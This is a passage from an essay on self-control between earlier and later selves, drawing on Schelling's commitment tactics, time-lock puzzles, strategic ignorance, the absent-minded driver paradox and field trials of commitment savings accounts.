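This result depends on how much it costs to destroy the key. Below 5, the earlier self destroys it whether or not her later self will remember. Above 10, perhaps because the cabinet also holds medicine that she might need in the night, she would sooner let the later self have the whisky than lose the key. Only then does the later self's memory get her the drink. Schelling noticed that hiding things from oneself is especially hard when they have to be "available for finding at some legitimate time", and in such cases destruction is usually too expensive as well. (The earlier self might do better if she could choose the hiding place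 at random and keep no memory of it.)

### Schelling's tactics against someone who knows them

*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) describes how Schelling took bargaining tactics he had developed for negotiations between states and applied them to conflicts within one person. One of his early examples, from 1956, was a man who values a house at \$20,000 but wants to pay only \$16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. Buying at any higher price would gain him less than \$4,000 and cost him \$5,000, so he can tell the seller the truth.

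The buyer's bet works only if the seller knows about it, and a penalty deters a later self only if she knows about it. But the seller cannot cancel the bet, whereas the later self inherits the earlier self's legal rights, including the right to cancel arrangements. This weakens several of the tactics recommended in Schelling's *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984).

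Removing an option works well even when the later self knows the plan. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, had heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 or 10, soon after breakfast, and served nothing else at lunchtime. A diner who remembered at lunch why he had ordered a salad still couldn't switch to pie. People accept worse prices for this protection. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people often bought coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail prices, although a larger stock would have been cheaper.

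Removal can fail because the later self may replace what was removed. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swears that he has finished with them, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. The time he spends looking is part of the evasion cost. Schelling sorted habits partly by the time between temptation and act, which is seconds or minutes for a cigarette and minutes to hours for a drink, depending on where the person is. A gambler who needs a slot machine is easier to stop than someone who bites his nails, because the nails are always there.

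A penalty can still work when the later self knows about it, but only if somebody will impose it. Schelling suggests promising \$100 to a political candidate one despises for every cigarette smoked without a day's notice. A bet with a friend is harder to arrange. If he is a real friend, Schelling points out, the stake is his respect rather than the money. If he isn't, and the sum is large, the loser probably won't have to pay, because the courts won't enforce the bet. Handing the money to a third party beforehand helps, since the later self then has to get it back instead of just refusing to pay.

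People also try to punish themselves. Someone might decide that if he sleeps through his morning exercise, he will miss the baseball on television that evening. Schelling counted three "people" in this scheme: one who makes the rule, one who wants to stay in bed, and one who has to give up the baseball. People told Schelling that it worked, and when he tried it himself he found that it could. This is puzzling because missing the game can't undo the lie-in. The evening self therefore seems to have no reason to miss it, and the morning self, expecting him to watch, can go back to sleep. Perhaps the evening self gives up the game because he knows that letting himself off once would ruin the scheme for good.

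Delay works differently, because it lets the later self have what she wants if she waits. Schelling imagines an implant that causes pain when it detects nicotine, but the smoker can switch it off on three hours' notice. During those hours he can change his mind and reset the timer. Some people do the same on their honour, letting themselves smoke or drink whenever they like provided they give notice first. They seldom give it, and when they do, they almost always withdraw it before the time is up.

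Schelling thought this "comes close to deception", because the smoker might not agree to wait if he knew that he was going to change his mind. But present bias can explain much of it without any deception. The drinker's whisky scored +2.5 only because the pleasure was immediate. If she has to wait three hours, and that is long enough for the pleasure to count as future, the drink scores −2.5, as it did the night before. A later self who understands this has no reason to give notice. If she panics and gives it anyway, she will prefer to cancel for nearly three hours afterwards. It is still puzzling why anyone sticks to the waiting period without an implant, and Schelling admitted that he could not describe how the two selves collude. Delay is useless against a lasting change of values, such as that of the Russian landowner in Parfit's story, who would willingly wait three hours, or three years,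 to get his estates back.

Rules are more vulnerable to a later self who knows them, because she can look for loopholes. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. This worked well on most days, but it led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoon and on flights west across the Atlantic, when the afternoon lasted longer, and to a lot of token sandwiches before he drove home from the ski slopes. He concluded that a limit of zero is easier to enforce than a ration. A bright line like that leaves the later self nothing to argue about, however well she knows it, but she can still cross it. If the rule has no separate penalty, only the shame or loss of confidence that comes with breaking it can deter her. Schelling warned that people who raise those stakes, for instance by announcing a New Year's resolution as the ultimate test of their character, suffer more when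 they fail. Bright lines are most useful when combined with a penalty, because they remove the easiest way to dodge it, which is to argue that it doesn't apply.

When the earlier self hands control to somebody else, success depends on how that person responds to the later self. In the passage of Homer that Schelling quotes at the start of his 1980 essay, Odysseus prepares for this by ordering his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The crew also have wax in their ears, which presumably protects them from his arguments as well as from the Sirens' song. The drinker is clever and unhappy, and her sister, who has no such protection, will have to listen to her explain why tonight is different.

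The law won't be much help to the sister either. Schelling explained in 1982 that an American who checked into a residential weight-loss clinic could not give the clinic the legal right to hold him. He could agree to pay no fee unless they kept him, but when he asked to leave, they had to let him. "One cannot make a legally binding promise to oneself", because one could always release oneself from it. He could, however, join the army to get away from his old habits, and the army could hold him to his contract because it had its own interest in keeping him. The most reliable helper is therefore someone who has a reason to refuse the later self apart from the earlier self's request. Schelling considered contracts from which a person could not release the other party, and lists that people could join to make it an offence to serve them alcohol, but he recommended only cautious experiments with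 them.

### A later self who is just as clever

In *How to Do What You Want*, the programmer and blogger Daniel Reeves (2020) argues that most advice about self-control overlooks the fact that the later self who wants to eat pie or browse the web is "every bit as smart" as the earlier self who made the plan. He says she will see through lists, small rewards and new routines, and won't care about them. He concludes that only commitment devices work, because only they constrain what she can do.

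Reeves is clearly right about tricks that depend on the later self believing something false. Schelling mentions people who set their watches a few minutes fast to avoid being late. Anyone who remembers doing this can subtract the minutes. A smoker might be able to quit if his doctor told him the next cigarette would kill him, but he cannot ask his doctor to lie and then believe the lie. Self-administered rewards are doubtful too, because the later self can take the reward without doing the work.

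The claim is less convincing about lists and small chunks of work, which can work without deceiving anyone. In the task example, the later self knew all about the smaller task and did it because it took only 2 units of effort up front. Breaking a thesis into pieces could work the same way if each piece has some benefit of its own. Shopping for food just after breakfast, another of Schelling's suggestions, also involves no deception, since it leaves the decision to a self who isn't hungry. Reeves's conclusion is also partly true by definition, because he counts anything that meaningfully constrains the later self as a commitment device.

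Many later selves are not as clever as Reeves assumes. He concedes that the alarm clock across the room is an easy example, because the person it works on is groggy. If Elster is right that the wayward self usually thinks only about the current episode, even a flimsy device may work most of the time. Assuming equal cleverness is still a useful test of a plan, because a device that passes it doesn't depend on the later self thinking poorly.

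Reeves thinks that people mostly fail because they do not commit hard enough. He asked his readers which of seventeen devices they had used. Deleting games from a computer got the most votes, with 1,609, and buying small bags of sweets instead of the cheaper large ones got 1,262. Certificates of deposit with withdrawal penalties got only 128. He considers most of the devices superficial fixes. The poll shows which devices his readers remembered using, but field trials are needed to test how well they worked.

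Reeves's own remedy is a contract with a large sum of money at stake. He helped found Beeminder, which runs on such contracts, so he has an interest in the answer, but his reasoning about their design fits the model well. Suppose someone promises to forfeit money unless she loses 20 pounds in a year. No single slice of pie will decide whether she succeeds, so each slice seems worth eating, and she may end up starving herself for the last two months. Beeminder instead draws a path from her present weight to her target, wide enough to allow for ordinary fluctuations, and makes her pay if she goes above it on any day. When she is near the edge, one slice could lose her the money the next morning. Reeves says she should lose the bet even if she later gets back on the path, because otherwise she could always tell herself that she would catch up.

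He goes further in what he calls a "crazy theory". Some people have surgery that makes overeating painful, which he guesses costs about \$20,000. He suspects that risking the same sum every day might prevent overeating without the operation. He had not found anyone willing to try it.

### Whose side to take

Reeves treats talk of several selves as a figure of speech. He has no doubt that the self who deserves help is the one true self, whose judgement immediate consequences have not distorted. Strotz was less sure. He thought that "consumer sovereignty", the principle that people should get what they choose, had no meaning for a person whose choices conflict over time. In practice, though, he was willing to trust people to divide their resources among future dates, provided that none of those dates was close. In the task example this favours the self at time 0, for whom the effort and the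 benefit are both still to come.

Schelling at first seemed to agree. In 1980 he imagined a man whose pain will last thirty minutes unless he presses a button, which he can do after the first five minutes. Pressing it stops the pain for that day, but the pain returns each day until he endures the full thirty minutes. Schelling wrote that a friend who could disconnect the button would do so, and that he himself would thank the friend afterwards.

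Two years later, thinking about Ahab and the hot iron, Schelling was no longer sure what such thanks would prove. If somebody hurts one man so that another may live, the survivor's gratitude doesn't show that it was right. He imagined recovering from the iron, thanking the people who had held him down, and then learning that his other leg needed the same treatment, and he wondered whether he would take back his thanks. He also distrusted his own courage, since nobody was about to burn him. He decided that he couldn't weigh an hour of his own agony against the rest of his life, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's survival. He concluded that he was just taking sides when he favored the Ahab who wanted to live.

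His doubt is a serious problem for Strotz's suggestion. Someone who decides well in advance is free of present bias, but she also isn't feeling the pain of the task. The planner at time 0 estimates the effort at 6. If she has forgotten how unpleasant it is and the true figure is 11, the task is worth $0.5\times(10-11)=-0.5$ even by her own way of counting, so the later self who skips it is correcting a mistake.

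The cases are harder when nobody has made a mistake. Most people would help a man with a bad heart keep to his diet, but they are less sure about someone who starves herself to look like a film star and occasionally gives up and has a good meal with friends. If a man impulsively gives his overcoat to a shivering stranger and regrets it the next day, it isn't obvious that his friends should have stopped him. Elster proposed that the authentic self is the one who plans ahead and sets constraints. Schelling suspected that searching for an authentic self might be a mistake, because both selves could be authentic, and the problem would then be how to treat them fairly.

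Elster's test would also fail if the wayward self learned to plan. Schelling worried that if the law enforced promises to oneself, the wrong self might act first, and Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the drug in the house. Even without such a law, the wayward self can bind later selves. Strotz pointed out that people who borrow to pay for a present pleasure do this as firmly as people who sign up to a savings plan. Whichever self is in charge at the time can act first, so a drinker having a bad night can order a case of whisky for the next morning.

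## Keeping part of the plan from the later self

Hiding the key didn't help the drinker against a later self who remembered where it was, but she can hide it without knowing where it is. She puts the cabinet key in one of two identical tins and an old bicycle key in the other, shuffles the tins with her eyes shut, and leaves one in each hiding place. Tomorrow evening she will remember all of this, but she will have time to open only one tin. She finds the key half the time, so the earlier self loses $0.5\times10=5$ on average. That is the same as her loss against a later self who had forgotten the plan, and less than the 6 she loses by throwing the key in the river.

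More tins would reduce the expected loss. With $n$ tins and time for the later self to open $k$, it is $10k/n$, so with five tins and time for one it falls to 2. The earlier self still has a key, because she can open every tin next week. The drawback is that her chance of finding the key during the night is the same whether her reason for wanting it is good or bad. If she needs the medicine in the cabinet, she is as likely to be locked out as if she wanted the whisky.

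### A watch that is wrong by an unknown amount

Like hiding a key, setting a watch fast fails because the person playing the trick is also the one it has to fool, as MEL Magazine observes. It may still work when she is in too much of a hurry to subtract the extra minutes, which is why one LessWrong commenter keeps the clocks at home a few minutes fast.

A habitually late LessWrong user found a better version, described in *Experiments with a random clock*. The user first asked a friend to set the watch forward by 0 to 10 minutes without revealing how much, and later used a short computer program to do it. If the watch shows 7:59 and a talk starts at 8:00, anywhere from one to eleven minutes may be left. The wearer knows everything about the scheme except the number of minutes added, and so can't subtract it to work out the real time.

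The uncertainty makes people earlier only if they mind being late more than being early. Suppose the wearer minds each minute late three times as much as each minute early. With a correct watch, she would arrive exactly on time. With the random one, she should arrive when it shows two and a half minutes past the appointed time, which gives her a one-in-four chance of being late. She will actually arrive between seven and a half minutes early and two and a half minutes late, and on average two and a half minutes early. If she minded both errors equally, she would aim for the middle of the range and on average arrive on time, as she would with a correct watch.

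The user's median lateness fell from nine minutes to one. This is one person's record over a few days, and the user admitted wanting the experiment to work and perhaps taking more care as a result. The user also had to keep from learning the correct time, which meant turning off the clocks on the computer and phone and avoiding the microwave clock. Other people still gave the time away, for instance by saying that it was 10:03 and they should start, so the user reset the watch about once a week.

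### Secrets that other people hold

Instead of shuffling tins, the drinker could ask a friend to hide the key. If she has a chance $r$ of talking him into telling her where it is, the earlier self loses $10r$ on average, so the friend is a better option than two tins if he would give in less than half the time. He can also tell her where the key is if he judges that she needs the medicine. But he might move away or forget where he put it. *Time-lock encryption* accepts that handing over a secret is fine if one trusts the holder absolutely, but examines whether cryptography could remove the need for trust.

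Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen time, including the person who sent it. One of their methods spreads the trust among several people. A standard technique called secret sharing splits a secret into, say, five shares, any three of which are enough to recover it. The drinker could divide the combination of a safe among five friends. If each has a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, her chance of persuading at least three is about 16%. Two of the friends can also lose their shares without locking her out for good. (Friends who hear the same sad story may not be independent, of course.)

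Rivest and colleagues also describe an agent who would be harder to persuade. This agent publishes a new secret number every hour. Anyone can ask the agent to encrypt something with a number due at a particular future hour, but the agent never decrypts anything. If the drinker has encrypted her combination until nine on Sunday morning, the agent can help her on Saturday only by revealing Sunday's number early, which would betray everyone else relying on it. A corrupt agent might still sell the number, so they recommend combining several agents with secret sharing.

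### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Their other method needs no agents. The sender leaves the secret in a form that anyone can recover, but only by doing a long calculation. Each step of the calculation has to depend on the result of the step before, so the work can't be shared among computers. Encrypting the secret with a short key and throwing the key away would not work well, because the solver would try keys until one fitted. She might find the right key early, and a hundred computers could search a hundred times as fast as one.

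Suppose the drinker's whisky is in an electronic safe, which takes its combination directly from her computer so she never sees it. She sets the puzzle as follows.

1. The computer picks two large prime numbers at random, $p$ and $q$, and multiplies them to get $n$. It also calculates $\varphi(n)=(p-1)(q-1)$.
2. She chooses a delay of $T$ seconds and estimates how many squarings a second, $S$, the solver's computer will manage. The puzzle will need $t=TS$ squarings.
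3. The computer encrypts the combination with a random key $K$, which is too long for anyone to guess.
4. It picks a number $a$ and disguises $K$ by adding the result of squaring $a$ over and over, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder on division by $n$:

$$C=K+a^{2^t}\pmod n$$

5. It saves $n$, $a$, $t$, $C$ and the encrypted combination, and erases everything else, including $p$, $q$ and $K$.

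To open the safe, the later self has to recover $K$. She squares $a$ and takes the remainder, then repeats both steps on each new remainder until she has done them $t$ times. Then she subtracts the final remainder from $C$. Nobody knows a way to skip ahead or to divide much of the work among several machines.

The earlier self did not have to wait, because she knew $\varphi(n)$. Powers of $a$ repeat in a cycle whose length divides $\varphi(n)$, so she could replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $\varphi(n)$. Take $p=7$ and $q=11$, so that $n=77$ and $\varphi(n)=60$, and let $a=2$ and $t=6$. Squaring six times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The shortcut is to note that $2^6=64$ leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and that $2^4=16$. (Numbers this small soon repeat themselves. With large random primes, this is not a practical worry.)

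The later self remembers the shortcut, but to use it she needs $\varphi(n)$, and finding that from $n$ is as hard as factoring $n$. If the primes are large enough, factoring takes far longer than doing the squarings. She therefore knows from the plan how long she will have to wait and why. The earlier self must erase the primes, because the later self could solve the puzzle at once if she had a copy.

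A time-lock puzzle opens only after a computer has worked on it without stopping, so a ten-year puzzle occupies a machine for ten years. If nobody starts it for five years, the secret comes out after fifteen. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best for delays of less than a month. Like the tins, the puzzle has no provision for opening early when someone needs medicine.

The earlier self also has to guess how fast future computers will be. In 1999, a computer science laboratory at MIT sealed a time capsule with a puzzle meant to last 35 years. Rivest writes in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he measured about 3,000 squarings a second and set some 80 trillion squarings to allow for faster machines. At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken about 845 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019 after running ordinary software for three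 years and three months, and a second team needed only two months with specially designed hardware. The guess is much easier for a weekend's delay, but it would be hard again if the later self were far more capable.

### Declining to find out

A person may also choose not to learn a fact. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study someone with time-inconsistent preferences who consumes something that affects her future welfare, without knowing by how much. They show that she may stop learning before she finds out, even though learning is free, because she cannot control what her later selves will do with the answer.

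Suppose a drink gives the drinker 10 units of pleasure at once and does long-term harm of either 14 or 30 units, with equal probability, depending on her liver. The earlier self wants her to abstain in both cases. The later self counts future harm at half its value, so she abstains only if she expects more than 20 units of harm. If she knows nothing about her liver, she expects 22 and abstains. If a test shows 14, she drinks, and by the earlier self's reckoning she is 4 units worse off. If it shows 30, she abstains, as she would have without the test. The earlier self should therefore refuse the test.

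That would change if the lower figure were 4, because the drink would be worth having and she would want to know. Not knowing helps when the news might be good enough to tempt the later self but not to justify the drink.

The later self can spoil this by taking the test. If the result were in her handbag when somebody offered her a drink, she would look at it, because by her own standards she would gain 3 if it was 14 and lose nothing if it was 30. The earlier self is safer if results take a week to arrive. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model the later selves can learn too, but each has successors of its own to worry about, and for some beliefs each of them stops learning. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, every equilibrium of this kind is better for the successive selves than the one in which they learn everything.

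The tempted self can use ignorance as well. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of people offered restaurant-style meals chose not to look at free calorie information. The people most at risk then ate significantly more. In the paper's model, a person avoids knowing what the meal does to her future self because guilt would spoil her pleasure.

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, work out when ignorance pays for someone who doubts her own ability. A project costs effort $c$ now and brings a benefit $V$ later if it succeeds, which it does with probability $\theta$, her ability. With beta for present bias and an ordinary discount factor $\delta$, the earlier self wants her to try whenever $\theta$ is above $c/\delta V$. The later self tries only if she believes it is above $c/\beta\delta V$, which is higher. If she would try without further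 information, ignorance is better when

$$\int_{c/\delta V}^{c/\beta\delta V}(\delta\theta V-c)\,dF(\theta)\;>\;\int_0^{c/\delta V}(c-\delta\theta V)\,dF(\theta)$$

where $F$ describes how likely she thinks each level of ability. The left side is what she would lose by learning that she is only moderately able and giving up on something worth doing. The right side is what she would gain by learning that she is hopeless and saving herself the effort.

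Suppose $c=6$, $V=20$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=1$. The earlier self then wants her to try if her chance of success is above 30%, but the later self will try only if it is above 60%. Her chance is 90% with probability 0.6, 50% with probability 0.3 and 10% with probability 0.1. The average is 70%, so she will try if she learns nothing more. Learning her chance would lower her expected payoff by $0.3\times(10-6)=1.2$, because she would not try when it is 50%, and raise it by $0.1\times(6-2)=0.4$, because she would not try when it is 10%, so she does better not to find out. If the 50% chance had probability 0.1 and the 10% chance had probability 0.3, she would still try without information, but she would do better to find out.

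Someone so unsure of her ability that she was not going to try has nothing to lose by finding out how able she is. People with more confidence have more to protect, and some will even put themselves at a disadvantage to protect it. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people drink or stay up late before an exam. They do worse, but their mark is weaker evidence of their ability.

### Forgetting on purpose

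People often cannot avoid learning the news. Bénabou and Tirole therefore let the earlier self influence what she will later remember. She can dwell on praise, avoid people who remind her of a failure, or look for reasons to think a critic was biased. This takes effort and only changes the odds that she will recall the news.

Their later self knows that she does this sort of thing. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, give an example in which two-thirds of people receive bad news about their ability and three-quarters of those manage to forget it. Someone who remembers no bad news belongs either to the third who never had any or to the half of the population who had some and forgot. The chance that she really had none is

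$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/2}=0.4$$

Her clean memory raises her estimate of the probability that she did well from a third to 40%, which may be enough to keep her working. A naive person would take the same memory as proof. Like the woman with the tins, she knows the whole method but not how it turned out this time.

The model assumes that she forgets more than the news. If her later self remembered the particular effort she made to forget something, she would know that there had been something to forget. She can therefore remember her general habit of making such efforts, but she must forget part of what she did.

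This harms people whose news really was good, because they cannot be sure that they haven't forgotten something bad. Bénabou and Tirole compare them to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to tell him anything unpleasant. They conclude that looking on the bright side can help a person when tasks are very hard relative to her willpower. When tasks are only moderately hard and present bias is not too strong, she is better off being honest with herself.

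Even so, she may go on deceiving herself. The more bad news she represses, the less her later self trusts her memory and the smaller the danger of overconfidence. This makes repressing the next piece of bad news more attractive. Charles Darwin, whom they quote, instead wrote down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

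### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also cause trouble between selves who want the same thing. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. To get home he must take the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has passed another.

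If he must choose one action for every exit, he can never get home. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. But he can also leave it to chance each time. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it is $4/3$. A driver who could remember would get 4, so forgetting lowers his expected payoff by $8/3$. A chalk mark on the dashboard would solve the problem, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids. Real people may fail to arrange them. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) argues that people with present bias put off setting reminders, just as they put off the tasks themselves.

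Now the driver reaches an exit. On this plan he always gets to the first one and gets to the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives a probability of $1/(1+2/3)=0.6$ to being at the first. If he could choose a new $p$ from here on, he would expect

$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,\bigl(4(1-p)+p\bigr)=1.6+1.2p-1.8p^2$$

At $p=2/3$ this is 1.6, but at $p=1/3$ it is 1.8. So he wants to drop the plan, although his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing unexpected. Yet if he continues with probability $1/3$ at both exits, he averages $4/3-1/3=1$, no better than the motel. The only plan he would not want to revise this way is to exit with probability $5/9$, which averages about 1.19.

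If the calculation at the exit is wrong, it is because it assumes that he reached the second exit by following the old plan. If he is at the second exit now, he passed the first in the same state of mind and presumably did the same calculation there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there was no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there and must take his action at the other exit as given. If he expects to follow the plan at the other exit, leaving now is worth $0.4\times4=1.6$. Continuing is worth $0.6\times(\tfrac13\times4+\tfrac23\times1)+0.4\times1=1.6$ as well, so he has no reason to change the plan. Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, arguing that a correct description of the problem would never treat two points on one journey as a single decision.

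Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that these assumptions were reasonable but not required. They questioned why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should treat this as no evidence of what he will do at an identical exit later. They also pointed out that Gilboa's version, which treats the driver as two agents, allows one agent to exit and the other to continue. This would give an average payoff of 2, which no plan made in the bar can achieve.

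Others have traced the paradox to the driver's beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects it with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of one-third, while "halfers" say one-half. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered a way of forming beliefs similar to the halfers' and thought the paradox remained.

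The case for sticking to the plan seems stronger to me than the case for revising it, because a driver who revises it at both exits does worse.

Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. But planning and acting may not agree under every kind of forgetfulness. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs variants in which the best plan is no longer the best thing to do when the time comes, and in which a driver with more information can do worse than one with less.

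## How well people bind later selves who remember being bound

Over the past two decades, economists have offered locks and penalties to thousands of people and recorded what their later selves did. Such an arrangement can fail because the earlier self never adopts it, it is too weak to change what the later self does, or the later self finds a way around it. Knowing the plan matters most in the last case, which is also where the trials offer the least evidence.

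### Locking the money away

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to design a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each saver chose a date or an amount and could withdraw nothing until she reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it offered no financial reward for accepting the restriction. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but it required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document, so that savers could not withdraw early just because they had changed their minds.

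The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, whom they had assigned at random to three groups. They offered the account to 710 people, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. A second group got a visit encouraging them to save in their ordinary accounts, and a control group got no visit.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about \$8) more among people offered the account than in the control group, or about 82% of what they had at the start. That average includes people who turned the account down. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers could not distinguish the average effect of the account from that of the visit. The result is clearer for whether people increased their savings at all. Those offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely to have done so than the control group, and about 6 points more likely than those who only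 got a visit.

Hardly anyone seems to have tried to get round the lock. Nobody used the emergency exceptions in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues noticed that someone saving towards an amount could borrow the missing money from a friend for five minutes and withdraw everything, but found no sign that anybody had. Within the year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 signed up for another locked term.

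However, many of these later selves had little to gain by breaking in. Half of the accounts contained only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 people who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within a year. The account stopped people from taking money out but did not make them add any, so a later self could still spend her wages. The bank offered automatic transfers from another account, but only two of the 202 savers agreed. Many said they did not use their other accounts regularly enough. Far more, 167, bought a small locked box to save in at home. The bank kept the key, but the box was easy to break.

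It is also unclear how many of the savers were trying to oppose themselves. Women who gave time-inconsistent answers in the survey were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, which fits that explanation, but the researchers found no clear pattern among men. Some savers may have wanted to keep money away from relatives.

### Staking money on not smoking

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial, run on the same island, in which the later self could lose her savings. Bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street. They offered 781 of them an account with a minimum opening deposit of 50 pesos, and encouraged them to add each week whatever they would have spent on cigarettes. A collector picked up the money from most customers. After six months, the bank tested their urine for nicotine. It returned all the money to anyone who passed,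 and gave the money to charity if someone failed or did not take the test.

Only 83 people (11%) signed. Even so, the offer raised the chance of passing a surprise test a year after enrolment by between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted people whom they couldn't test. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed. Another group received cards with pictures of the damage smoking does, which had no detectable effect. The trial could not separate the effect of the money at stake from that of the collector's weekly visits. (Two of the researchers had ties to stickK.com, a website for commitment contracts: Karlan was its president and Zinman an adviser.)

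Of the 83 people who signed, 54 still did not pass at six months. Their later selves had helped decide how much they would lose, because the stake grew only if they kept paying in. Those who failed had mostly stopped paying in early and forfeited an average of 277 pesos, while those who passed had built up about 1,080. A smoker who was losing interest in quitting could keep her penalty small by no longer paying the collector. The figures don't prove that small stakes caused the failures, since people who expected to pass had less reason to limit their deposits.

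Smokers could also beat the six-month test. The bank arranged it up to four weeks ahead, and a smoker could pass by giving up for as little as a few days. Someone who understood this could have smoked for most of the six months and still collected her money. Of the 29 people who passed, 15 failed the surprise test six months later. The test results alone cannot show how many of them cheated the first time. Some may have, but others had probably quit and relapsed. One woman, who worked in a bar where people kept offering her cigarettes, told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist, and that she started again some time after the programme ended.

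When staff checked with a random sample of these smokers, more than 90% could describe the main features of the offer, including the loss of their money if they didn't stop smoking. But the trial did not measure how many also realised that a few days' abstinence would save the money.

No money depended on the surprise test, so the 14 people who passed both tests were no longer abstaining to protect their savings. Perhaps the device had given them time to stop needing it.

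### Penalties that people set too low

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, let people choose their own penalties. The trial enrolled 913 people from poorer areas of Mindanao and nearby Camiguin, all with a large expense coming up, such as school fees. A bank marketer helped them draw up savings plans and offered each a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Half could then make the plan binding by promising fixed deposits every week or two and setting a penalty that would go to charity if they defaulted. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation involved in the trial, the bank closed the account of anyone who fell more than two deposits behind and returned their savings minus the penalty. A quarter of the sample could instead open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. The rest got no further offer.

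Of the people offered the penalty account, 27% took it, compared with 42% of those offered the locked account. By the date people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, the offer of the penalty account had raised bank savings by 429 pesos and the offer of the locked account by 148. The penalty account's larger effect seems to come from the promise to make deposits, which the locked account did not require.

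Of the people who accepted a penalty, 55% defaulted, more than half of them right after opening the account. Those who defaulted lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. An earlier version of *When Commitment Fails* (John 2015) reported that 80% had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

John suggests that these people knew they were present-biased but underestimated how much. In the earlier example of a task that costs 6 units now and brings 10 later, only a penalty above 1 would move a later self whose beta was 0.5. Suppose the earlier self believes that her beta will be 0.55. She then expects the task to be worth

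$$-6+0.55\times10=-0.5$$

and she sets a penalty of 0.6, which looks sufficient. When the time comes, doing the task is worth −1 and skipping it is worth −0.6, so she skips it and pays. She would have been better off without the penalty. If she had been more deluded and believed her beta would be 0.65, she would have expected to do the task anyway and would not have signed up. A little self-knowledge can therefore cost more than none.

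The later self in this example knows the whole plan, but she doesn't have to be clever to get out of it. She compares the penalty with the effort and pays the penalty. The earlier self misjudged how strong the temptation would be, and a later self who remembered the plan's details poorly would probably have defaulted too.

John measured how well people understood their own bias by combining their choices between money now and money later with their answers about temptation. Those who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to sign, but those of them who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. In John's model, even someone who understands herself perfectly may refuse a penalty large enough to bind her, because she would also have to pay it if she lost her income.

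Bad luck could explain some of the defaults, but John doubts that it explains most. Savers tended either to stop immediately or to complete the plan, whereas illness and lost work should have interrupted people at every stage. This is a good argument against bad luck, but it does less to rule out the possibility that some people signed because a marketer was sitting in front of them, then changed their minds the next day.

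### Stronger stakes and easier targets

John also compares how often people kept their commitments in other studies. Those studies define success differently, so the figures give only a rough idea of how well each device worked.

| What people committed to | Accepted | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing weight to win a bet | All had already bet | 20% | The stake, \$143 on average |
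| Never going 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | The stake, \$58 on average |
| Attending at least one prepaid appointment for high blood pressure | About 14% | 34% | The fees, 90–135 rupees |
| Being sober when tested, in exchange for payment | 49% if free, 32% if it cost them money | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day in lost payments |
| Reaching a target for data entry | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

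The data-entry workers did much better than the others. John points out that they had chosen cautious targets and that the researchers, not the workers, had set the large penalty. A person who underestimates her own bias cannot make the Philippine savers' mistake of setting the penalty too low if somebody else sets it. An easy target also leaves the later self less to resist because it takes less effort to reach.

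Removing an option avoids the problem of setting a penalty. In a laboratory study that John cites, 38% of people chose, when it was free, to block their own access to a tempting story while they did a tedious task. Those who blocked it had no further decision to make.

### What people show by signing

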